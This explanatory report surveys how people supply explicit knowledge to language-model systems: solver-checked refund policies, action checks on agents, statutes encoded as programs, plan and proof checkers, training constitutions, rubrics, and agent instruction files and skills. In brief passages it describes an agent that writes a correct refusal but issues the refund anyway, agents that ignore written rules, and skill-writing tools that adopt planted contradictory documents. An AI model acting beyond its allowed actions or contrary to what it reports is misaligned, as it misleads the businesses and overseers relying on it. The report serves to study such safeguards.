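An invented online shop has this policy: "You can return an item for a refund within 30 days of delivery. Final-sale items are not refundable unless they arrive damaged." Someone at the shop turns it into three rules:

1. If more than 30 days have passed since delivery, no refund is due.
2. If the item was a final-sale item and did not arrive damaged, no refund is due.
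3. In every other case, a refund is due.

A customer writes that a final-sale coat arrived 12 days ago in perfect condition but is too small. The chatbot drafts the answer "You are within 30 days, so you can have a full refund." The check then runs as follows:

1. A language model translates the exchange into the terms of the rules: 12 days, final sale, not damaged. It records the chatbot's claim as "a refund is due".
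2. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical statements, looks for a case in which the rules, the facts and the claim all hold. Rule 2 excludes every such case.
3. The checker returns the verdict "contradicts the policy", names rule 2, and adds that under these facts no refund is due.
4. The chatbot receives this error and drafts a new answer, that final-sale items are refundable only if they arrive damaged. The new answer goes through the same check.

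The solver approves a claim only if it finds no contradiction between the claim and the rules and facts, and no case in which the rules and facts hold but the claim is false.

| Facts from the conversation | Can a refund be due? | Can it not be due? | Verdict on "you can have a refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final sale, 12 days, undamaged | No | Yes | Contradicts the policy |
| Ordinary sale, 12 days | Yes | No | Follows from the policy |
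| Final sale, 12 days, condition not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not settled |

For the unsettled case, the solver can return two examples, one with a damaged coat and one with an undamaged coat, which gives the chatbot a reason to ask the customer about the coat's condition. If both searches fail, the facts and rules cannot all be true together. This would happen if someone added the rule "members always get a refund" without changing rule 2, and a member then returned the coat.

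An approval guarantees that the answer follows from the rules, given the facts as the system recorded them. This holds for every approved answer, however the customer phrased the question. It leaves several things unguarded:

- The rules may be wrong or incomplete, and the checker enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one.
- The translation may be wrong. If the customer writes that the zip came off in the parcel and the system records "not damaged", the checker blocks a refund the shop owes.
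- An answer may include promises that the rules have no terms for, such as "the money will reach you tomorrow".
- The customer may give a false delivery date.
- An AI agent with access to the payment system may write a correct refusal and issue the refund anyway.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) deals with the last problem by checking actions instead of text. Before an agent uses a tool, such as one that pays refunds, a program tests whether a reviewed policy allows that action, given trusted records and what the agent has already done. In the shop, the delivery date would come from the order database, which would also solve the problem of the customer's false date. The guarantee still depends on the formal policy and the records.

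The people at the shop supply a different kind of knowledge than the pharmacists in the earlier examples do. A pharmacist's dosing rule can be false, and a model with enough data might learn a better one. A refund policy is whatever the shop decides. If the shop cuts the refund period to 14 days, past data won't contain the new rule, so somebody has to supply it. This doesn't settle whether an expert must also write the rule in logic.

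### Letting a model translate the policy

Amazon sells such checks, called Automated Reasoning checks, through its cloud service Bedrock. Bayless and colleagues describe the underlying method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). A company supplies its policy as an ordinary document. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a language model translates the document into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, and produces structured rules that pair each formal expression with a plain-language version. People who know the policy can guide and correct this translation, but Bayless and colleagues treat their help as optional.

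A language model translates each answer into the same formal terms, and a solver tests it against the rules. Where correctness matters most, the system translates the answer several times and checks that the translations are logically equivalent. Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99% on their benchmarks, meaning the system almost never certified a statement that did not follow from the policy.

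A checker can have high soundness and still fail to approve many correct answers. One that approved nothing would have perfect soundness, and requiring several translations to agree reduces the number of approvals. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of three translations is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. All three are then wrong together in about 0.01% of cases, but all three are right in only 86%, so about one correct answer in seven gets no approval. Translations by the same model probably share some errors, which would make wrong approvals more common than in this example. A company choosing such a checker also needs to know what share of correct answers it approves and what happens to the rest.

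An expert who can't read SMT-LIB has to trust the plain-language version when reviewing the policy. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied the same difficulty with access policies, the files that determine who can open what in a company's cloud storage. They found that language models explain such policies fluently but cannot reliably reason about their exact effects, even when the model's own explanation serves as the specification. An expert may therefore approve a model's paraphrase that misstates what the formal policy does.

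Their tool computes an exact description of the requests that a policy allows, then has a language model simplify it for people to read. The tool measures how closely the simplified description matches the exact one, and shows the exact one instead if the match falls below a threshold the user sets. In their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. Although this result covers only one sub-task, the size of the gain suggests that experts can vet formal rules well if the readable version is faithful to them.

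### Statutes as programs

Tax and benefits laws are much longer than a refund policy, and they are full of exceptions that override other provisions. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language of the same name, from the French research institute Inria, for translating these laws into code. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together, putting the code for each passage next to the legal text it implements. The lawyer can then compare the two line by line, and when parliament amends an article, the programmer knows which code to change.

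Catala combines general rules and exceptions the way statutes do. Section 121 of the US tax code, one of the paper's test cases, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income, and raises the limit to $500,000 for some couples who file jointly. In Catala, each provision can stay where it is in the law, with the second marked as an exception to the first, whereas in an ordinary program a programmer would have to work both into one instruction. If two exceptions apply to the same person and neither has priority, the program returns an error instead of choosing one, so a lawyer can settle the question.

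Merigoux and colleagues also encoded the French family benefits, and in doing so found a bug in the official implementation. A single bug is only anecdotal evidence, but they found it while reading the statute closely enough to write it down exactly, as the method requires.

Catala provides the symbolic half of a system and contains no neural network. A language model can supply the other half by translating a person's circumstances into the program's inputs. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested this arrangement in *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025), using a benchmark of invented tax cases based on parts of the US tax code. The benchmark includes a hand-written program that expresses the statutes in the logic programming language Prolog, and this program solves every case.

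A model can answer a tax case directly, or it can translate the statutes and the case into Prolog and leave the calculation to a solver. If someone has already encoded the statutes, the model needs to translate only the case. In tests, translating the rules in advance and showing the model formal versions of similar cases improved results dramatically. The estimated cost of the remaining errors, based on real tax penalties, fell well below what Americans pay on average to file their taxes.

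These results support having experts work on the statutes and leaving the individual cases to the model. But the benchmark's statutes never change, so in that respect it is easier than practice. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that existing legal reasoning systems still depend on experts to write and maintain their rules, and have no connection to the ordinary-language texts agencies use to deal with the public. Language models can make that connection, but how reliably they turn legal text into rules depends heavily on the prompt.

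### Checking plans

Unlike a chatbot's answer about a refund, which makes one claim, a plan may have dozens of steps, each of which changes what is possible next. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem, a robot hand rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. Its formal model lists the preconditions and effects of every action. To put a block down, for example, the hand must be holding it, and afterwards the hand is empty and the block is on the table. A checker can simulate a plan step by step and report the first action whose preconditions are not met.

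Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a general design for such systems:

1. A user describes the problem, and a language model helps fill in what the description leaves out.
2. The language model guesses a plan.
3. Translators, often language models themselves, convert the plan into the format each checker needs.
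4. "Hard" checkers test correctness, for example whether the actions are possible and fit the budget. "Soft" checkers assess matters such as style, and may be language models.
5. If any hard checker rejects the plan, a controller combines the error messages into a new prompt, and the model guesses again.

Experts help build the formal model once per domain, and users complete the description once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated attempts that follow. Correcting plan after plan would take too much of people's time, and their hints could lead the language model to the answer, making it look more capable than it is.

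With feedback from a checker, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, compared with about 34% on a single attempt. With the same kind of feedback, it solved 70% of problems in Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, but only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. In all three cases, every plan the system returned was correct according to the formal model, but a checker can't guarantee that the language model will produce an acceptable plan.

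If a model gets each attempt right with probability s, and the attempts are independent, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. With s at 0.34, 15 attempts should solve more than 99% of problems. The model actually solved 82%, so attempts at the same problem are not independent, and the model repeatedly fails some problems even when it receives error messages.

The guarantee depends on the checker never accepting a wrong answer. Suppose that the checker is another neural network, which accepts every right answer and a share a of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

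(1 − s) × a ÷ (s + (1 − s) × a)

Suppose a neural network checks a model's answers, accepting every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 10% of the time, 31% are wrong, because the model makes many more wrong attempts for each right one. To keep that share below 1% in the second case, the threshold that *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* adopts, the network could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 900. A language model can translate a problem into logic for a sound checker, as Amazon's does, but the guarantee then covers the translated problem, which may differ from the original.

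In a 2023 test on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 scored lower when it criticised its own answers than when it gave its first answer. It failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

### Correcting the planning model

In this design, people contribute the formal model of the domain. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the first draft of that model. They gave it short descriptions of 41 actions in three domains, including 22 for a one-armed household robot, and it wrote each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems.

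Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the drafts, which contained just over 400 parameters and conditions. An automatic validator could catch the three syntax errors, but the other 56 were factual. For example, GPT-4's action for picking up an object did not account for something else being stacked on top of it. People corrected the factual errors by writing comments in ordinary English, such as "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed", and GPT-4 changed the PDDL. This took 59 messages, because GPT-4 needed one reminder and introduced two new errors. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors and could not fix all of them even with feedback.

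The team then used the corrected models for 48 planning tasks.

| Who plans | Household (27 tasks) | Logistics (21 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with errors from a checker using the corrected model | 48% | 33% |
| A conventional planning program using the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

The same knowledge helped a conventional planner, which searches systematically, far more than it helped a language model that guesses and receives corrections. GPT-4 often repeated the same plan despite the error messages, though it had only eight rounds of feedback per task. The conventional planner's few failures came from GPT-4's translation of the user's request into a formal goal. GPT-4 was better at following wishes that the formal model could not express, such as bringing the fork before the plate. The conventional planner sometimes did odd things that no rule forbade,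 such as putting a knife on a toaster.

The 59 messages were needed only once, since the corrected models work for any later task in the same domains. However, the comparison covers only corrected models, so it does not show how many of the 48 tasks would have failed without the students' corrections. An error in an action that no task uses would not make any task fail.

The claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for newer models. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems without a checker, and 52.8% of those with misleading names. A checker therefore has far fewer errors to catch on easy problems, but it still provides a guarantee that a high success rate does not, and it remains more valuable on unfamiliar problems. *Certified Correctness* reports a similar design in mathematics, where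 a system reached 95.08% on miniF2F, a set of competition-level problems, with a proof checker testing every step it accepted.

### Proving properties of software

A plan checker tests one plan at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input a program might receive. The proof starts from a specification, and a proof assistant checks that each step follows. The two main proof assistants in this work are Rocq and Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how a computer checked the AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. In both assistants, a small core program does the checking, so a language model can write the proof by any means and the program will reject a wrong step.

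In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that call a library with huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. According to РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude turned these tests into formal specifications, then wrote the proofs, which Rocq checked. When a proof failed because the library had a bug, Claude could repair the code and prove the repaired version. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has around 600,000.

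The formal specification required relatively little from the people involved. Tests that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already ran determined where each proof starts, and any assertions in them, such as "this value is never negative", became part of the specification. The only other requirement, the same for every library, was that the program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Nobody had to describe what each library is for. This made the work possible at such a scale, but it also means that a library can return a wrong answer and still meet the requirement, unless its test checks the answer.

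EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux. They apply only to single-threaded programs. Still, the proofs exposed faults that years of random testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

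More specific properties take more human work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system proved that the encryption code in the messaging app Signal does what its specification requires, working on the compiled program instead of the source code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to connect the program's instructions to the specification, and flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The team spent most of its effort on the specifications, which it drafted with the agents, and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The proof is in the spec*, based on their work at Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and so has an interest in the matter.

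A theorem about a verified compression library shows why the question is hard. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* explains that, under this theorem, compressing any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This property is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover corrupted files, because the compressor didn't produce them.

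### What stating the property is worth

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic measured how much it helps to tell a model which property to check. The experiment used 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. A logic bug is a case in which software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code and looked for inputs that triggered each bug. In half of the trials, the researchers also told it the rule that the code was supposed to follow.

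| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with a solver | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 suspected |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

This is close to a removal test for supplied knowledge. Using informal arguments, the model found every bug when it had the rule and fewer than half when it didn't. But the researchers already knew which bug each rule would expose, while a programmer writing rules for new code has to think of the right one among hundreds.

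Newer models also depend less on people to state the rule. Reviewing code without the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain came from memory, because models from Opus 5 onwards recognised most of the bugs that had become public by 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the number found still rose from one to five.

Even a complete proof leaves some things for people to check. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists them for encryption code in the programming language Rust. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read them, but users have to trust the compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's core program, and the formal specification. People have to review and test the specification carefully to establish that it matches the published encryption standard.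 The proofs also do not cover side-channel leaks, such as an attacker learning a secret key by timing the program.

Models can draft specifications as well as proofs. In the workflow of *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a model writes the formal specification from documentation and a description of what the code should do, and a user reviews it and reports any errors. Programmers are then in the same position as the shop's staff reviewing a formal refund policy, and a faithful plain-language version would help them for the same reason.

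An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating code from Rocq into Lean. The tool automatically generates the theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. This approach works when a new program has to do exactly what an old one did. It doesn't help with a shop's new refund policy or a pharmacist's rule for a new drug, because no earlier program contains them.

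## Giving language models written principles, rubrics and instructions

The shop in the refund example could skip the logic and write its policy in plain English in the instructions its chatbot reads before each conversation. Most people who give explicit knowledge to an AI now do it this way, by writing text that a language model interprets. The text may be principles or scoring criteria used during training, or instruction files the model reads while the system runs.

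### Whether written instructions count as symbolic

A written policy resembles symbolic knowledge in that people can read it and change one sentence while leaving the rest alone. A sentence can also be as exact as code. For moving a database, Anthropic's *Best practices* for instruction writers recommends naming one command and forbidding any change to that command. For reviewing code, where context matters, it recommends general directions. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, treats instruction files as software and applies ordinary engineering principles, such as giving each file a single job.

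In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to giving instructions a defined meaning. They restate each instruction as a condition and a required behaviour, then label it after every run as followed, not followed or not covered. In one example, an agent ignored "Settle the total in USD" because all the orders were in euros and it saw no need to convert anything. The label shows only that the agent did not act on the instruction, so another agent examines whether following it would have helped and why the first agent skipped it. A language model assigns the labels, though, so an instruction's meaning still depends on how a model interprets it.

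That dependence is the argument against calling text symbolic. In the solver version of the refund policy, rule 2 blocks a refund on every undamaged final-sale item. A chatbot that reads the same sentence may refuse one customer and give a refund to another who tells a sadder story. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of this difference on coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code on their own. Agents complied with 67.0% of the rules when they only read them in their instructions, and with 88.3% when a tool turned the same rules into checks outside the model.

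The effect of written instructions also depends on the model that receives them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, gave seven models the same human-written instructions. On 103 tasks, the instructions raised the scores of the strongest models by 29.2 points and those of the weakest by 1.2. The researchers picked those tasks because the instructions helped stronger models more, which exaggerates the gap. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the model had broken a requirement stated in the instructions, so missing information was rarely the problem.

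Reading a written policy does not make a chatbot neurosymbolic by the strict standard of Mättas and colleagues. It seems fair to call such text explicit knowledge that becomes symbolic once something other than the model determines its meaning. A builder can convert the few sentences that must always hold into checks and leave the rest as text. In deciding whether a system is a centaur, the label matters less than whether people can change the knowledge and whether the system performs worse without it. Researchers have measured this drop in performance more directly for text than for most kinds of rule.

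### Principles that shape training

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document of principles that it calls a constitution. The first version, from 2023, drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Techstrong's *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. During training, the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers. People write the principles once, and the model applies them to as many answers as training requires.

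SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) explains that Claude struggled to apply the guidelines in the first version of the constitution to situations they did not mention. This weakness is familiar from expert systems. The January 2026 version therefore gives reasons as well as instructions. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as an 84-page document that names Claude as its main reader. It keeps some firm prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text to generate training examples and to rank the model's responses.

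Reasons may carry over to new cases better than rules do, but it is harder to check whether an answer follows them. Anyone can tell whether an answer helps to build a weapon, but two careful readers may disagree about whether it showed good judgement. Anthropic admits in *Claude's new constitution* that the model's outputs may not always live up to the document. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values before Anthropic had published it. The text had clearly affected the weights, though a model can recite a principle without acting on it. To change what the model learned from a paragraph, Anthropic has to train it again, as with a rule in a semantic loss.

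In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), the developers write short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the answer apologises briefly" or "the answer lectures the user". They also write rules for which statements should hold for each kind of request. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb should apologise and not lecture. A language model estimates whether each statement is true of an answer, and a formula with adjustable weights combines the estimates into a reward, the number that training is designed to increase. The developers add this to a second reward for helpfulness.

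OpenAI compared this method with training on people's judgements of safe and unsafe answers. On a score that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, training with the rules reached 97.1 and training on human judgements reached 91.7. The rules also needed little human data, and when the policy changed, developers could update them without collecting new judgements. A company can define good refusals in a few sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in subjects where experts struggle to state what makes an answer good.

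### How a rubric becomes a number

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth a number of points. Teachers have long marked essays this way. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, uses criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The grader can be a person or a model.

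Suppose a patient with failing kidneys asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and a physician has written three criteria for the answer.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains that ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a dose of ibuprofen anyway | −4 | Met | Not met |

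An answer's score is its points divided by the maximum possible, which is 8. Answer A gets 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points, for a score of 0.5. Answer B gets 5 points, for a score of 0.625. These scores can serve as test results or as the reward in rubric-based reinforcement learning, where training pushes the model towards answers like B.

The rubric depends on the physician's judgement for its points as much as for the wording of its criteria. With a penalty of 2 instead of 4, answer A would score 0.75 and training would favour it despite the suggested dose. Training would also favour answer A if the grader overlooked the dose and gave it a perfect 1. Neither answer asks whether the patient has other symptoms, but neither loses points for this because no criterion mentions it.

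A rubric is easier to inspect than a set of human preferences, because a second physician can dispute the −4 or add a fourth line. But it covers less than the pharmacists' dosing rules, since these three criteria fit one question about ibuprofen. Whether a model trained on them answers better about other painkillers depends on what it generalises from many such rubrics.

### Instruction files for coding agents

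Instructions that the model reads while it works need no training. Programmers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a software project, with notes for coding agents. The notes may describe how the code is organised, which tools to use and how to run the tests. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file, and *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that these files are generally long and hard to read.

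Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. Four coding agents fixed bugs and added features in 138 tasks from 12 real projects, and hidden tests decided whether each attempt succeeded. Each agent worked with no file, with a file it had generated, and with the developers' own file. The model-written files lowered the success rate by 2% on average, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Chance could explain either change, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). On 300 further tasks from popular projects that had no developers' files, the model-written ones made almost no difference to the success rate. The model-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

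The agents followed the files. When a file named a particular tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't named. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the cost. Following the instructions did not help them pass the hidden tests, though. Those tests check whether the code works but not whether it follows the team's conventions, and those conventions may be why the team wrote the file. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only requirements that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

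In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) examined why the agents failed. In 288 runs on 17 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, context files made no measurable difference to success. The near misses came from faulty design or a bug in an otherwise sensible solution, and no fact about the project would have fixed them. However, the study was so small that it could have missed even a large effect, and other evaluations have found that such files raise success or save time.

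One of Khatri's projects suggests that people can usefully add facts missing from the code. The project's instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, which cut the average attempt from about 45 minutes to 34. This result comes from only five tasks, but the explanation is plausible because the code doesn't include the tests' running time.

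A wrong note influences a model as much as a correct one. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 320 runs comparing agents with and without a one-sentence fix. Agents without the fix followed an out-of-date instruction file over the code in about 90% of choices.

### Human-written against model-written skills

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent at first sees only each skill's name and description, and opens the rest if it looks useful. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills and built the main test of whether skills work. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, from fixing software to analysing company filings, and an ordinary program marks each result pass or fail. People wrote the skills used in the test and were not allowed to include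 the answer to any task. The agents had to decide for themselves whether to open a skill.

Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the combination. By field, it was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), where models probably already have more of the relevant knowledge. In one task, agents had to use US government data to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they passed 1.9% of the time, mostly because they used an unsuitable statistical method. With a skill that named the distribution US hydrologists use as a standard, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models may well have come across that distribution in training, but the skill specified that it was the one to use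 for this task.

Short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7, although just five tasks had skills that long. Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do. With skills, the cost of an attempt fell from $1.73 to $1.67 for GPT-5.5 in one agent program and rose from $5.21 to $6.74 for Claude Opus 4.7 in another.

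Li and colleagues then had three of the combinations write their own skills. One session of the agent read the task and wrote a skill without solving it, and a fresh session attempted the task with that skill. This is close to a removal test, because it shows whether the person supplied anything the model could not have written.

| Agent and model | No skill | Model-written skill | Human-written skill |
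|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Poor content explains only part of the loss. When the researchers read a sample of the runs, they found that the solving agent often never opened the model-written skill, and that in Claude Code the work of writing sometimes left the task itself unfinished. Some skills were confidently wrong, too. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model's skill insisted that the measurements were in millimetres, and the answer came out wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against exactly that assumption. (The benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimetre reading as well, so this example is weaker than it looks.)

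*SoK* (2026) reports that model-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points in an earlier release of the benchmark, so the size of the loss depends on the set-up. The lack of a gain is more consistent. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test on investment management, in 97.7% of cases agents opened the skills they had written, but those skills rarely improved accuracy.

The gain from human-written skills is probably smaller in everyday use than in SkillsBench, whose reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of well above average quality. Yang and colleagues found only a small average gain for every model over 607 tasks, including SkillsBench's 87. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when agents must pick the right skills from among irrelevant ones or search for them in a collection of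 34,000.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Since the summer of 2026, models have caught up with people at writing skills when they can do research or test their drafts. Two studies compared several ways of producing a skill on SkillsBench tasks.

| Who or what wrote the skill | Wang, Wei and colleagues, four combinations | Tao, Wu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 35.9% | 45.5% |
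| The agent itself, in one go | not tested | 42.9% |
| A standard skill-writing tool | 40.6% and 42.2% | 48.0% |
| People | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| The study's own method | 55.8% | 60.7% |

*SkillAlchemy* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model search the web to write skills. The method identifies what a task description leaves unsaid, looks for evidence on each point, and keeps a procedure as a general instruction only if the sources support it beyond a single case. This takes about 23 minutes per task. The resulting skills perform about as well as the human-written ones, since the 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. In a small pilot study, skills produced by standard tools without web access did slightly worse than no skill at all.

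Those web pages are manuals, code and problem reports, most of which people presumably wrote. The study therefore suggests that nobody has to write up human knowledge again for the model, but it is only weak evidence that the knowledge has become unnecessary. Human-written skills still did clearly better in media production, where the model's versions tended to leave out the exact settings for steps that often go wrong. The choice of sources also matters. When the researchers planted a document that contradicted the right procedure, SkillAlchemy never turned it into an instruction, but the four other automatic methods did in 9 of 16 cases.

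In *Skill∞* (2026), Tao and colleagues had an agent revise its own skills by trial. The agent tried out a draft, read the records of its failures, wrote up to four new versions and passed each to a separate reviewer. It used GPT-6 Luna, which is in OpenAI's newest generation of models but is not the strongest of them. The agent's skills scored 4.3 points higher than human-written skills overall, with the largest lead in mathematics (92% against 40%), but human-written skills scored higher in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. On the tasks that only human-written skills had solved reasonably often, those skills scored 58.5% and the agent's scored 29.2%. This comparison favours the human-written skills, because the researchers selected the tasks on which those skills had done well.

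The agent also had a slight advantage, because it revised its skills after seeing them fail, while the human-written skills were not revised. McDermott's experts got most of their rules from watching failures, so people might also have improved their skills if given the chance. Optimising each skill took about 8.7 million input tokens (word fragments), and the method works only where a program can mark the results reliably.

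Some other results are inflated because the model practiced on the test tasks. Tan and colleagues let a model that failed a task rewrite its skill, up to five times, and retry the same task. GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks with no skill, 90 with its first draft and 143 after revision. This is a good way to get a particular job done, but some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, and the result does not show that the skill would help with a new task. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own notes on how to answer questions from databases, and the notes raised its accuracy by 19 points on tasks that it had not seen. The paper warns, however, of overfitting to a small sample of past runs.

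A stronger model can also take the place of the human author. *Learning by Doing* (2026) turned a stronger model's successful runs into skills for weaker ones, and pass rates rose in all 26 comparisons. The skills added little where the weaker model already knew the procedure. In one set of office tasks, the weaker model used the skills to solve 73 to 94 tasks per comparison that it had failed without them, but it failed 14 to 32 that it had previously solved.

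All these methods need something to learn from, whether a document, a test or a successful run. None of them would reveal that the shop had just shortened its refund period. The text that people still have to write may therefore shift from procedures to decisions, preferences and local facts, such as how long the tests take.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes removing a rule that told Claude to write almost no comments in code. The rule prevented many bad comments by older models, but it was wrong for some users and some complicated code, and newer models choose well without it. Whoff, in *Claude Fable 5 dropped this morning*, quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that skills written for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Claude Fable 5 and can make its work worse. Whoff judged 13 of his own 31 skills obsolete within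 hours of the release. In *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), an Anthropic author finds that the quality of the work now depends mainly on how well the user clarifies what the model cannot know.

This is the experience of one company, Anthropic, and its users, and the company has an interest in presenting its models as needing little guidance. SkillsBench does not yet show stronger models gaining less from human-written skills. GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate without skills, gained 15.8 points from them, while the weakest model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained 4.1.

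## Letting people inspect and correct what the model uses

A pharmacist who writes a dosing rule knows what is in it. A trained model also relies on patterns that nobody wrote down, and some of them are wrong. Before a person can correct such a pattern, somebody has to put it into terms the person understands. The work then runs in a loop:

1. A program displays the model's logic as rules, named concepts or curves.
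2. A person changes whatever looks wrong.
3. The program puts the change back into the model, so that its answers change too.
4. The team measures the effect on cases the person did not see while editing.

Many tools that explain a model stop after step 1. A doctor who sees the model relying on the wrong thing can only override its answers one patient at a time. Four kinds of display let people do more.

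| What the person sees | What they can change | How the change takes effect | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of rules | Add, delete or reword a rule | The program runs the new list | All |
| A decision tree | A question in the tree, or the number it tests against | The program rebuilds the network from the edited tree | All |
| The concepts detected in one case | The value of a concept | The model recalculates its answer | That case only |
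| A curve for each input | The shape of the curve, or whether it counts at all | The model adds up the new values | All |

Of these methods, correcting a concept is the closest to human oversight, because it doesn't change the model for the next patient. But unlike rejecting the model's answer, a correction records which part of the reasoning was wrong.

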